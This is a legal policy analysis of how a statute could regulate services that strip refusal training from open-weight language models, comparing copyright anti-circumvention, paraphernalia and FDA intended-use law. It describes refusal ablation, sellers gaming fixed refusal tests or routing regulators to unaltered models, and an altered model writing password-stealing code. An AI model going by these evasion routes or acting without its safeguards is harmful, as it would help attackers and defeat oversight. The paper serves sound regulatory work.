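Suppose a regulator tries 100 hazardous prompts on three models. The original refuses 95, a deliberately altered copy refuses 5, and a copy that a company fine-tuned for customer service refuses 70. These figures are invented. Treating the prompts as a random sample of all hazardous requests, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share refused and n is the number of prompts.

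| Model | Share refused | Margin at 100 prompts | Margin at 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | ±4.3 points | ±1.4 points |
| Customer-service copy | 70% | ±9.0 points | ±2.8 points |
| Deliberately altered copy | 5% | ±4.3 points | ±1.4 points |

One possible rule would prohibit any alteration that lowers a model's refusal rate by 20 percentage points or more. The customer-service copy's measured rate fell by 25 points. With 100 prompts for each model, the true fall could be anywhere from 15 to 35 points, so the regulator can't tell whether the company broke the law. With 1,000 prompts, the range narrows to between 22 and 28 points, and the company has clearly broken the law, even though the law shouldn't prohibit this kind of alteration.

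A rule that applied only to models refusing fewer than 20% of hazardous prompts would separate these two copies, even with 100 prompts. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, used a similar cut-off in their experiments to decide when an attack had stripped a model's refusals. But real fine-tuning can remove more refusals than in the invented example. One of the models that Cao and colleagues trained on harmless data complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, and a fully retrained Llama 3.1 8B complied with as many as 84.4%. Both would fall below the cut-off. When the researchers repeated the same training on the same data with a different random starting point, harmful compliance differed by up to 26 percentage points, and testing each model on more prompts does not reduce that variation.

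A refusal rate can show that a model has lost its safeguards, but not that anyone meant to remove them. The statute should therefore use a refusal-rate threshold to define which models it covers and require separate proof of the seller's purpose or knowledge.

The test should also measure each hazard separately. If it has 200 prompts on each of five hazards and a seller removes only the refusals about hacking, the model might refuse 5% of the hacking prompts and 95% of the rest, for an average of 77%. By that average, it looks safer than the customer-service copy, although it will help with almost any cyberattack.

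A seller can easily cheat on a fixed, published test by training the altered model to refuse only those 100 prompts. It could then score 95 and sell a product that refuses 5% of what a customer is likely to ask. The regulator should draw new prompts for each test from a secret pool and publish the method with some examples, so that honest companies can check their own models. It should also vary the form of the questions. Proud and Fram trained models to refuse simple geography questions and found that the models could still pick out the right answer when asked yes or no about each candidate. The regulator must also test the exact version on sale. Rager and colleagues found that a compressed copy of R1 1776 still gave refusals in line with Chinese censorship, which Perplexity's own fixed test had missed. A seller that hosts its model could recognise the regulator's account and send its queries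 to the unaltered model, so inspectors should buy access anonymously.

The legislature could also limit the law to models above a measured level of danger. An altered copy of a weak model gives an attacker little help, and most of the about 3,500 altered models made with Heretic would probably fall outside the law. In comments on California's AI policy, LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends using computing power as a first filter for deciding which models a law covers, supplemented by capability tests. It also recommends definitions that track risk, resist circumvention, and stay clear and flexible. Computing power is a clear measure, but for removal services the legislature should count the computing power used to make the original model, since altering it takes almost none.

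Capability tests track risk better, but someone has to run them. An agency could test each major open-weight release and publish a list of covered models, so that a seller could look up GLM-5.3 to see whether the law applies to altered copies of it. Abliteration was selling its version three days after Z.ai released the weights, so the agency would need the power to list models provisionally. It would also have to remove models from the list as defences improve and the models' abilities become common. The law would still need a refusal threshold as well as a danger level, because the unaltered GLM-5.3 would also be on the list.

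### Exemptions

Under an anti-trafficking rule, researchers can experiment on their own copies of a model without an exemption, but they need one to send an altered model to a colleague or hire a contractor to alter a model for them. Security testers also need an exemption to buy hosted access to an altered model.

Leaving such exemptions until later can cause trouble. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement this change in 2015, Google, Facebook and others objected that the definition covered tools defenders use every day. The department did not adopt the proposal as written, and negotiators later added exemptions for work such as disclosing vulnerabilities.

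Section 1201 had several exemptions from the start, and some would transfer well to an AI statute. Its government exemption covers federal, state and local officials and their contractors. The same wording would protect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and any outside firm it hired to strip a model's safety training for testing.

The exemption for encryption research requires the researcher to have obtained the work lawfully, to need the circumvention for the research, and to have made a good-faith effort to get permission. An AI version should drop the last condition, because it would give Meta a chance to delay research into the weaknesses of its own models. The provision on tools is more useful, because it lets a researcher supply them to a collaborator or to someone verifying the results. A similar provision for AI would let a university send altered weights to a named laboratory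 for replication but not post them on Hugging Face. Courts also consider whether the researcher told the copyright owner about the findings, and a similar factor for AI would encourage researchers to warn developers.

Section 1201 exempts security testing only if the owner or operator of the computer being tested authorises it. It also permits people to distribute tools made solely for such testing. A penetration tester with a client's written permission could meet an equivalent condition, but Abliteration could not while it sells to anyone who can pay.

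The interoperability exemption lets people get past a lock when that is necessary to make separately written programs work together. The nearest AI equivalent is converting or compressing a model to run on different hardware. A drafter could expressly exempt this work in case it weakens some of the model's refusals.

Researchers asked for an AI exemption in the 2024 copyright rulemaking and did not get one. They wanted to study biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs from generative AI without risking liability for circumvention. According to the Federal Register (2024), opponents called the proposal overbroad and premature, and warned that it might extend to Blu-ray players. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption. It believed researchers who described a chilling effect, and it thought using a prompt to extract a model's hidden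 instructions could count as circumvention.

The U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption largely because it doubted that section 1201 covered the research. The obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from the platforms' control of their own services. The Office also worried that an exemption would imply that similar work outside its terms was illegal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* therefore presents the Office's reasoning as good news. To avoid that implication, a new statute should state that its exemptions do not make other research unlawful.

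The Librarian of Congress accepted the recommendation but agreed that AI research deserved wider attention from Congress. The Librarian also described section 1201 as ill-suited to fundamental questions about new technology. The next round is under way, and first comments are due on December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Any exemption it produces would apply only to copyright law, so it would not be a defence under a new AI statute.

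### Checking who qualifies

Self-certification is the easiest way to apply an exemption. The customer declares that she is a security tester, and the seller gives her access. This does not exclude anyone willing to lie, although a false declaration would give prosecutors a simple charge against a customer they could identify.

Under registration, an agency approves researchers and testers in advance. Sellers get a clear answer, but everyone has to wait and independent researchers may struggle to qualify. The government has already used a list of this kind. In June 2026, the Commerce Secretary exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, 2026). A list drawn up that way helps large, well-connected firms more than graduate students.

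Customer vetting leaves the checks to the seller. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a system in which most requests need no verification, but advanced biology, chemistry and hacking are open only to people whose institution confirms their affiliation. A third party would do the checking. Wybitul acknowledges that the system would reduce privacy, make access unequal, and inconvenience users when it misclassifies a harmless answer as dangerous. AI companies already vet customers for their most capable hacking models. *Policy Pulse* reported in September 2026 that Google had restricted its Gemini Cyber model to vetted defenders.

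Vetting works best for hosted access, because the seller can check customers before each session and close their accounts later. But sellers profit from approving customers, so the statute should set minimum checks and require sellers to keep records. For altered weights, registering named recipients is safer, because the supplier loses control once the recipient has the file. Neither vetting nor registration can work for weights on a public download page, so a research exemption should not cover posting them there.

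## Intent tests and the anti-circumvention precedent

A legislature that wants to prohibit deliberate safety removal but not accidental loss can use an intent test, which bases liability on the purpose for which someone designed or supplied a thing. The best-known example is Section 1201, the anti-circumvention part of US copyright law. It applies to the technical purpose of getting past a lock, and courts have mostly ignored what the customer does afterwards. Other statutes require a criminal purpose. Most removal services would break a law based on technical purpose, but few would clearly break one that requires a criminal purpose.

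### Three grounds of liability

Section 1201's two supply bans, one for access locks and one for copying locks, share almost the same wording. Under the official text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a product or service is illegal if any of these is true:

1. Its maker designed or produced it primarily to circumvent a lock.
2. It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention.
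3. The supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for circumvention, and the supplier knows this.

Judge Illston noted in *321 Studios v. Metro Goldwyn Mayer Studios, Inc.* (2004) that a plaintiff needs to satisfy only one of the three tests. Only the first is strictly an intent test. The second depends on what else people would pay for the product to do, and the third on how the seller markets it. All three also apply to a "part" of a product.

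### Does safety training control access?

The ban on supplying tools to bypass access locks applies only if a measure "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, but the measure need not be hard to defeat. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), the defendants argued that the encryption on DVDs was too weak to count. The court replied that the law would then protect only locks that nobody could break. When 321 Studios objected in a later case that the DVD keys were widely available online, Judge Illston answered that a deadbolt is still a lock even if burglars can buy skeleton keys. So the low cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safety training would not by itself prove that the training fails this test.

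The larger problem is that safety training does not restrict access to the weights. A person who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can open, copy and run the files without removing the safety training. Two appeals courts have found that similar facts defeat a claim. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), Lexmark's printers rejected a toner cartridge unless its chip completed an electronic handshake, which Lexmark said controlled access to the printer's software. But anyone who owned a printer could read that software directly from its memory. The Sixth Circuit compared the handshake to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front.

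*MDY v. Blizzard*, the World of Warcraft case, is an even closer precedent. Blizzard used a program called Warden to detect players who automated the game. The Ninth Circuit held that Warden controlled access to the live game world, which ran through Blizzard's servers, but not to the game's code, because players already had the code on their hard drives. By the same reasoning, safety training on downloaded weights is probably not an access control, although the login system around a hosted model could be. The ban on tools that defeat copy protection wouldn't help a developer either, since a model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent does not stop anyone from copying or adapting the weights.

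The recent AI cases under section 1201 mostly concern how companies collect training data, but one bears directly on refusals. Judge Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, considered a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI's web crawler had ignored its robots.txt files, which list the pages a site's owner wants automated visitors to leave alone. He dismissed the claim because a robots.txt file no more controls access to a site than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, and because OpenAI had not circumvented anything, since circumvention requires an act that disables the measure. Three days later he rejected an amended claim, explaining that the file has no effect unless the crawler's maker chooses to obey it (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*).

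Unlike a sign, safety training makes the model refuse whether or not the user cooperates, and refusal ablation disables those refusals. OpenAI's second defence would therefore probably fail for a removal service. The service could still rely on the first, because the user needs no password or other key to open the weights.

A developer would find more support in *Reddit v. SerpApi*. SerpApi sells a tool that allegedly gets automated queries past SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping bots off its results pages, and Perplexity allegedly used it to collect Reddit posts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge let the access-control claims proceed against SerpApi as a supplier and Perplexity as a user. He held that SearchGuard could control access even though any human could read the same pages, and compared it to a door that recognises residents' faces. A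 developer might argue that safety training likewise allows some requests and refuses others. But SearchGuard controls whether a scraper can reach the page, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model already has the whole file.

The ruling is also preliminary. Whitford (2026), in *Reddit’s US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, calls it a broad interpretation of the statute. Techdirt's *dmca 1201* reports that another judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi the same month but allowed Google to refile. This uncertainty is a further reason for a new AI statute to define safeguards itself.

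### How courts found purpose

Courts have rarely had trouble with the design ground. In *Reimerdes*, the hacker magazine *2600* had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, was one of its developers, and the defence argued that they wanted to play films on computers running Linux, which had no licensed DVD player. Judge Lewis Kaplan found that decryption was all DeCSS did, as Johansen and the magazine's publisher, Eric Corley, both admitted. He doubted the Linux explanation, partly because the program ran on Windows, but held that the developers' reasons did not matter. He ordered the magazine to stop posting the code or linking to copies elsewhere. The Second Circuit rejected a free-speech challenge and upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).

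321 Studios looked much more like an ordinary business. It sold software for making backup copies of DVDs through shops such as CompUSA, and TV Technology's *Judge rules software for copying DVDs is illegal* reports the company's estimate that it had sold about a million units. The company argued that customers had lawful reasons to copy films they owned, but Judge Illston held that a customer's lawful use was no defence for the manufacturer. One of the products could also copy unencrypted discs, but both contained a component that decrypted protected ones, and the statute covers components as well as whole products. She ordered the company to remove the decryption function or withdraw the products. If an AI statute used the same wording, Abliteration could not escape it by adding useful features, such as the optional layer where customers set their own rules.

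RealNetworks had a better case than either. It held a licence for the DVD encryption system, and its product, RealDVD, kept the copied film encrypted on the customer's hard drive and added a further layer to prevent sharing. The company sued first, in September 2008, for a declaration that the product was lawful. In *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Ass'n* (2009), Judge Patel nonetheless granted the studios a preliminary injunction. RealDVD let people play a film without the disc, which the system did not allow, and it bypassed two additional forms of copy protection. She accepted that a private backup might be fair use, but held that this did not make selling the tool lawful. RealNetworks settled in 2010, paid $4.5 million towards the studios' legal costs and gave up the product. Under a test like this, a removal service would gain little from showing that it tries to limit misuse.

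Two decisions in 2004 limited anti-circumvention claims. Chamberlain made garage-door openers whose radio code changed with each use, and Skylink sold a universal remote that could open them. The remote bypassed the changing code, but the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink because a homeowner does not infringe copyright by opening her own garage. Chamberlain had to show a reasonable relationship between the access and the rights that copyright protects. In *Lexmark*, Judge Gilbert Merritt wrote separately that he would require proof of a purpose to pirate copyrighted works. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* reports that some people considered such suits anti-competitive.

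In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit refused to require a link between circumvention and copyright infringement, so the appeals courts disagree, and the judge in *Reddit* declined to take a side. An AI statute can avoid this dispute by defining safeguards as protections against listed hazards, because that definition already links circumvention to those hazards.

### Penalties and the supply of DVD-copying tools

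Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A court can issue an injunction and award either actual losses plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, device or service. It can triple the award against someone who offends again within three years. Even at the $200 minimum, statutory damages for 321's million copies would have come to $200 million.

Criminal liability requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000. For a later offence, the maximums are ten years and $1 million. An AI statute with the same conditions would let a prosecutor charge Abliteration but probably not DeAlignAI, which gives its altered weights away.

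Wilfulness can be harder to prove than a product's purpose. Elcomsoft, a Russian company, sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe e-books. Judge Illston recounts that another judge refused to dismiss the criminal charges and found the law unambiguous about which tools it prohibited. A jury still acquitted the company in December 2002. Jurors said afterwards that they thought the product was illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break the law.

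Section 1201 drove DVD-copying tools out of ordinary shops, but it is unclear how far it reduced their overall supply. 321 Studios closed in August 2004, within six months of the ruling, and the developer of DVD Decrypter, a popular free program, gave it up in 2005 under legal threat. But other websites had copied DeCSS as soon as the studios went after it, and people can still download free programs that copy DVDs, some of them from servers outside the United States. There is no good estimate of how many people stopped copying, and the move to streaming would now make one hard to produce.

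A similar law for small AI models would probably also reduce the number of companies selling the service but leave plenty of free copies. It might achieve more against the largest models. Any home computer could copy a DVD, but few can run the full GLM-5.3, so many customers who lost a paid host could not switch to a free download.

### Statutes that name a criminal purpose

Under 18 U.S.C. 2512, the US ban on eavesdropping devices, it is a crime to make, possess or sell a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The maximum sentence is five years. A 1968 Senate report gave the example of a transmitter disguised as the olive in a martini. An ordinary tape recorder can also record people secretly, but its design doesn't make that its main use.

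A prosecutor can prove a bad purpose from a device's design, without a confession. In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty to selling StealthGenie, a phone app that monitored calls and messages while staying hidden from the phone's user, and paid a $500,000 fine. The app's concealment was evidence of its purpose. An altered language model has no comparable feature, because the same weights can write malware for a thief or a penetration tester.

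Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, applies to supplying a program only if it was designed or adapted primarily to commit one of the treaty's computer crimes and the supplier intends people to use it that way. The drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would find that almost impossible to prove. The article expressly excludes authorised testing. Abliteration would have a strong defence on both conditions, since its models can do nearly everything the originals could and it says it sells to defenders.

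Germany implemented the article in 2007 with section 202c of its criminal code, which punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making or supplying programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. The section left out the word "primarily" and did not expressly exempt testing. Security professionals were alarmed, and the German developer of KisMAC, a tool for examining wireless networks, stopped working on it. The manager of a security firm, a computer science professor and a Linux user then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

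In May 2009 the court refused to hear the complaints because none of the three faced a real risk of prosecution. It held that the section covers a program only if its developer meant it for crime and that intention shows outwardly, for example in the program's form or in how the developer sells it. A program is not covered merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. A tester who obtains genuine malware to check a client's defences does not intend to prepare a crime. This reading protects dual-use security tools well and would probably protect Abliteration too, unless the company began selling openly to criminals.

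Britain's Computer Misuse Act goes further. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply an article either intending it to help commit a computer offence or "believing that it is likely" to do so. The maximum sentence is two years. In 2018 Goncalo Esteves received a two-year sentence for offences that included running a website where malware writers could pay to check whether antivirus programs would detect their work. His case was easy because hardly anyone except malware writers needs that service. For dual-use articles, the Crown Prosecution Service advises prosecutors to consider how widely legitimate users rely on the article and whether the supplier gave it to a vetted list of professionals or posted it openly.

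The word "likely" causes trouble when a service has many customers. Suppose one customer in a thousand uses an altered model for a computer crime. For any single customer the chance is 0.1%, which nobody would call likely. For a service with 5,000 customers, the chance that at least one commits such a crime is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

These figures are invented, but a prosecutor could argue for the second calculation because a seller of hosted access supplies the same model to every customer. The same argument would work against almost any popular product, including a search engine. A drafter who borrows the British wording should therefore say whether "likely" refers to each customer or to the service as a whole.

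### Purpose to remove and purpose to enable crime

If a legislature copied the design ground of section 1201 and replaced the lock with a safeguard, it would prohibit products and services designed primarily to remove safety training. That would cover Heretic and alteration to order, but it would arguably miss Abliteration's API. A model that has already lost its refusals is the result of removal and not a tool for it, just as a decrypted film is not a decryption program. Copyright law deals with the film through the ordinary rules on infringement, and AI law has nothing equivalent. The clause therefore needs a second part:

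> No person shall offer to the public or provide (a) a product or service designed primarily to remove a covered safeguard; or (b) a model, or access to a model, knowing that someone altered it primarily for that purpose.

Part (b) also covers resellers and routers, who may not have altered the model themselves but know what they are selling. The alternative, which is closer to the Budapest Convention, would prohibit supplying an altered model with the intent that customers use it to commit a listed crime. The table compares these two approaches and the British one, which falls between them.

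| Supplier | Purpose to remove a safeguard | Belief that crime is likely | Purpose to enable crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | Yes, by its own account | Arguable | Hard to prove |
| DeAlignAI's free download | Yes | Arguable | No public evidence |
| Heretic | Yes | Arguable | No public evidence |
| Seller who offers a stripped model to fraudsters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company whose medical fine-tuning weakens refusals | No | No | No |

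A prosecutor could prove the first purpose against Abliteration from its own website. To prove the third, she would have to show what the company wants its customers to do. TechCrunch found that the model would write code to steal saved passwords, but that shows only that the company hasn't prevented this. The company says its customers are defenders and testers, as some surely are, and it could easily forbid crime in its terms of service. Without query records, the prosecutor may have little evidence to the contrary. In practice, a law that requires a purpose to enable crime would reach only sellers who openly state that purpose, and most of them are probably already liable for aiding their customers' crimes.

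The purpose to remove safety training is the better test, although, as in *Reimerdes*, a good motive would be no defence. A firm that strips models only for hospitals testing their own networks would break the law just as Abliteration would, and it would have to stop work until it qualified for an exemption. Under Merritt's approach in *Lexmark*, neither the firm nor Abliteration would be liable.

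A seller could also disguise its purpose. It might train GLM-5.3 on thousands of hacking exercises, sell the result as a better security model and call the lost refusals a side effect. Cao and colleagues showed that harmless training can have that effect, so the explanation could be true. Judge Illston could point to the component that decrypted DVDs, but fine-tuning spreads its changes through the weights, so there is no separate component to identify. The prosecutor would need the training data or the company's internal messages. A dataset full of requests for nerve agents, each with a helpful answer, would be strong evidence that the seller meant to remove refusals, while one made up of ordinary security exercises would prove very little. A clause based on knowledge would cover a seller that tested the model, saw that it no longer refused anything and sold it anyway, but a clause based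 on purpose might not.

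## Marketing tests

A seller can hide its purpose in a training dataset, but it still has to tell customers what it is selling, and a marketing test bases liability on what it tells them. Section 1201 includes such a test as its third ground, and fuller versions exist in general copyright law, drug paraphernalia law and the rules on which products count as medicines. Under these laws, the same product can be lawful or unlawful to offer depending on how the seller markets it.

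### Inducement in *Grokster*

Makers of dual-use products often rely on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision about Sony's Betamax video recorder. Some customers used the recorder to copy films illegally, but Sony was not liable because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. Abliteration could make the same argument by pointing to its customers who test security.

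A seller can lose that protection through its own words, as *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) shows. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people swap files directly between their computers. The Supreme Court's opinion cites a statistician's finding that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. The lower courts accepted the companies' defense that their software also had lawful uses, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that a distributor is liable for its users' infringement if it supplies a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that object by clear statements or other active steps.

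Much of the evidence concerned former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. StreamCast drafted an advertisement that asked Napster's users how they would get around the fee Napster planned to charge. StreamCast's drafts counted as evidence whether or not the company ran them, because they showed what it wanted. Grokster put codes in its website so that people who searched for "Napster" or "free file sharing" would find it. Both companies helped customers who wrote in about playing copyrighted films. Neither tried to filter out infringing files, and both earned more from advertising as people used the software more, but the Court said neither of those facts would have been enough alone. Grokster closed later that year under a settlement, and the trial court found StreamCast liable in 2006.

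Inducement also requires proof that someone infringed. The studios could easily show that, but a prosecutor would struggle to find a crime that a customer of Abliteration committed with its model. An AI statute that borrows this doctrine should make it an offence to promote and supply the product, even if no one can trace a later crime to it.

### What *Cox* left of secondary liability

The U.S. Supreme Court made the seller's own conduct even more important in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 25, 2026). Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, 163,148 notices of infringement in roughly two years. Over that period, Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court reversed the judgment against Cox, holding that a provider is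 not liable for contributing to a user's infringement merely because it knows that some customers infringe. The provider must have induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson objected to the new limit. Sotomayor warned that a provider could now safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that another company cut him off for piracy. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) criticises the majority for overlooking the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further dealings with people after they bought a video recorder, whereas Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could disconnect them.

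The criticism is stronger for hosted models, because Abliteration processes every query, whereas Cox only carried traffic. Under a rule like the one in *Cox*, however, Abliteration could keep serving a customer it knew to be a thief if it had not encouraged the theft and its model had substantial lawful uses. A legislature does not have to accept that result. The majority was unwilling to extend judge-made liability, and it noted that Congress usually imposes liability for other people's acts expressly. An AI statute should therefore state exactly when a seller is responsible for what its customers do.

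### Drug paraphernalia

Paraphernalia law deals with goods whose apparent purpose depends on where they are sold. The U.S. Code's *Drug paraphernalia* provision covers items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs, and a seller can go to prison for up to three years. It names some products, such as bongs and cocaine freebase kits. For everything else, it lists eight kinds of evidence that a court may weigh, all of which have some equivalent for altered models.

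| Evidence in the paraphernalia statute | Equivalent for an altered model |
|---|---|
| Instructions supplied with the item | Setup guides and sample prompts |
| Descriptive materials | Model card or product page |
| Advertising | Advertisements, social media posts and search keywords |
| How the seller displays it | Its name and its category on a hosting site |
| Whether the seller is a legitimate supplier of similar goods | Whether the seller has an established security business |
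| Share of the seller's total sales | Share of revenue from altered models |
| Legitimate uses in the community | How far defenders and researchers rely on it |
| Expert testimony | Refusal tests and evidence from security professionals |

The sales ratio would be particularly useful because it would separate Abliteration, whose business is altered models, from a cloud company that hosts thousands of models and hasn't noticed that a few don't refuse harmful requests.

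From 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Licensed shops paid $150, recorded each buyer's name and address for the police to inspect, and could not sell these items to minors. Whether an item needed a licence depended heavily on how the shop displayed it. Under the village's guidelines, an ordinary pipe needed one only if it was displayed near items such as roach clips (holders for the end of a cannabis cigarette) or books that encouraged drug use. A shop called Flipside, whose stock included a mirror with the word "Cocaine" painted on it, argued that nobody could tell what the ordinance covered. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). The Court read "marketed for use" as requiring a guilty state of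 mind in the retailer, and found that Flipside had clearly met the test by placing drug books close to pipes and coloured rolling papers.

Instead of imposing a ban, a legislature could copy the licensing scheme in Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside. Anyone who promoted a model as free of refusals would have to register, check customers and keep records. This law would be harder to defend on free-speech grounds than the village's, because the Court said that a government may ban promotion of illegal drug use, while using an altered model is legal.

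Twelve years later, in *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what a seller must know. Lana Acty ran a shop in Iowa that sold pipes and bongs and advertised "Free Base Kits" and a diluting powder named "PseudoCaine". She argued that "primarily intended" referred to the seller's own intentions. The Court disagreed and read the phrase as referring to an item's likely use. The prosecutor must prove that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the goods with drugs, but not that the seller wanted them to. The Court reasoned that a shopkeeper wants to sell her stock and does not care what happens to it afterwards, so requiring proof of purpose would let almost every seller escape conviction. The same is probably true of a company that sells access to a model by subscription.

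The decision also bears on the word "likely", which is hard to apply in the British computer-misuse offence. The Court looked to customers generally, so a box of paper clips does not become drug paraphernalia because one customer mentions that the clips would hold a joint. On that reading, one criminal customer in a thousand would not make crime an altered model's likely use, however many customers the seller has. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence about the customer base as a whole, which is hard to get from a company that keeps no record of queries.

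Sellers gain little by arguing that they misunderstood the law. In *United States v. Myers*, reported by Justia, a West Virginia shop owner wanted to show that distributors and similar shops had told him his pipes and bongs were legal. The trial judge excluded this evidence as irrelevant under *Posters 'N' Things*, and the appeals court affirmed.

### Intended use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a seller's claims to decide which rules apply to a product. US law defines a drug partly as something intended to treat or prevent disease, so a claim can make a food legally a drug. In 2009 the agency warned General Mills about claiming on Cheerios boxes that the cereal would lower cholesterol by 4% in six weeks. In the FDA's view, that claim made the cereal an unapproved drug, even though the recipe had not changed.

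FDA regulations describe intended use as the seller's "objective intent". The agency can show this intent from the seller's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of sale. A 2021 amendment clarified that a company does not intend an unapproved use of an approved drug merely because it knows that doctors prescribe the drug for that use.

An AI statute could define a class of "unrestricted models" in the same way, by the seller's claim that a model will answer hazardous requests other models refuse. The claim would trigger duties such as customer checks. A seller could avoid them by dropping the claim, as General Mills could by changing its box. That would be a good outcome for Cheerios, because the cereal is harmless and the regulator was concerned that people might rely on it to treat a heart condition. But an altered GLM-5.3 would be just as able to write malware after its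 seller dropped the claim.

### Abliteration's advertising in 2026

Abliteration has already changed its marketing language. In January 2026, its website offered customers a way to build without guardrails. By May, in *Refusal-resistant API for production LLM workflows*, the company addressed businesses whose "valid internal work" ran into refusals from ordinary providers. It denied that this was jailbreaking but invited customers to "run the prompts your default provider blocks".

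By September the home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, targeted red teams, trust-and-safety staff, machine-learning researchers, and defence and government users. The company had added the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned" and was promoting its optional rules layer, the Policy Gateway, which can allow, refuse, rewrite or redact a request, or escalate it for review. In the company's demonstration, the gateway blocks a request for help harassing a colleague but allows a red team's request for code to attack a known software flaw.

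The result under each doctrine depends on which use the statute forbids. None of the three versions openly invites crime, but all three offer a way to avoid refusals. They therefore look very different under a law against promoting safety removal than under a law against promoting crime.

| Test | January: without guardrails | May: "refusal-resistant" | September: red teams and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
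| Promotes crime (*Grokster*) | Unlikely | No | No |
| Customers likely to commit crime (paraphernalia law) | Weak evidence | Weaker evidence | Weaker evidence |
| Promotes removal of refusals on listed hazards | Probably | Arguable | Probably |
| Claims to answer hazardous requests others refuse (intended use) | Probably | Arguable | Probably |

The September wording is more respectable than the May wording but easier to use against the company under the last two tests. In May the company could have said it was only reducing over-refusal. The September wording addresses red teams and displays a request for attack code, so it plainly offers help with hacking, which any list of hazards would include.

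The gateway would help Abliteration a little against a *Grokster* claim, because the file-sharing companies in that case had built no filter. But each customer chooses the gateway's rules, so a customer who wants malware can permit it.

The September page also contains a list of search keywords that visitors do not see, including "ai with no restrictions", "no filter ai" and "claude refused prompt alternative". The list probably brought in few customers, because Google stopped using such lists to rank pages long ago, but like StreamCast's unused advertisements, it shows whom the company wanted to attract. It is weaker evidence than Grokster's codes because most people looking for a new Napster wanted free copies of commercial music, while someone whose request Claude refused may have a legitimate purpose, such as teaching biology, or a criminal one.

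### Disclaimers

People who share altered models often add a notice that the models are for research only. For example, huihui-ai, whose altered models Fafuła tested, has recommended on its model pages using them in research, testing or controlled settings and advised against using them in public commercial products. These notices do not prevent anyone from downloading the files.

Regulators and courts do not always accept a seller's disclaimer about how its product will be used. In December 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to several websites that sold semaglutide and similar weight-loss drugs labeled "research use only". It treated the products as drugs for people because the sellers also described effects such as weight loss. LimeWire, a file-sharing program, made users state that they would not use it to infringe copyright. In 2010 a federal judge in New York found the company liable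 for inducing copyright infringement and did not consider this statement a meaningful effort to reduce it. LimeWire had also bought Google ads that appeared when people searched for phrases such as "replacement napster".

A disclaimer deserves more weight when the seller acts on it. In *Cox*, the majority relied on the company's warnings, suspensions and account closures as evidence that it had discouraged infringement, though it had closed few accounts. A court might treat a removal service the same way if it bans crime in its terms and occasionally closes an account. The statute should therefore provide that a disclaimer is evidence of purpose and not a defence, and direct courts to consider whether the seller checks customers and cuts off those who break the rules.

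### Rewording and silence

A marketing test is easy to enforce because an investigator can save a web page in a minute, while a reliable refusal test needs hundreds of new prompts for each hazard. A marketing test also restricts code and research less than a rule about design does. A university that sends altered weights to another laboratory with a plain technical description has not promoted anything, and neither has a researcher who publishes a paper on refusal ablation.

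The weakness is that a seller can change its words without changing its product. Suppose Abliteration renamed itself, called its model Large v2 and advertised "a capable model for professional security teams". Customers who had read about the company would know what they were getting. The new page alone would prove very little, so investigators would need other evidence:

- Product names, including those in technical settings. In September customers still selected the GLM-5.3 version by typing "abliterated-model-large-v2".
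- Search keywords and the terms on which the seller buys advertisements.
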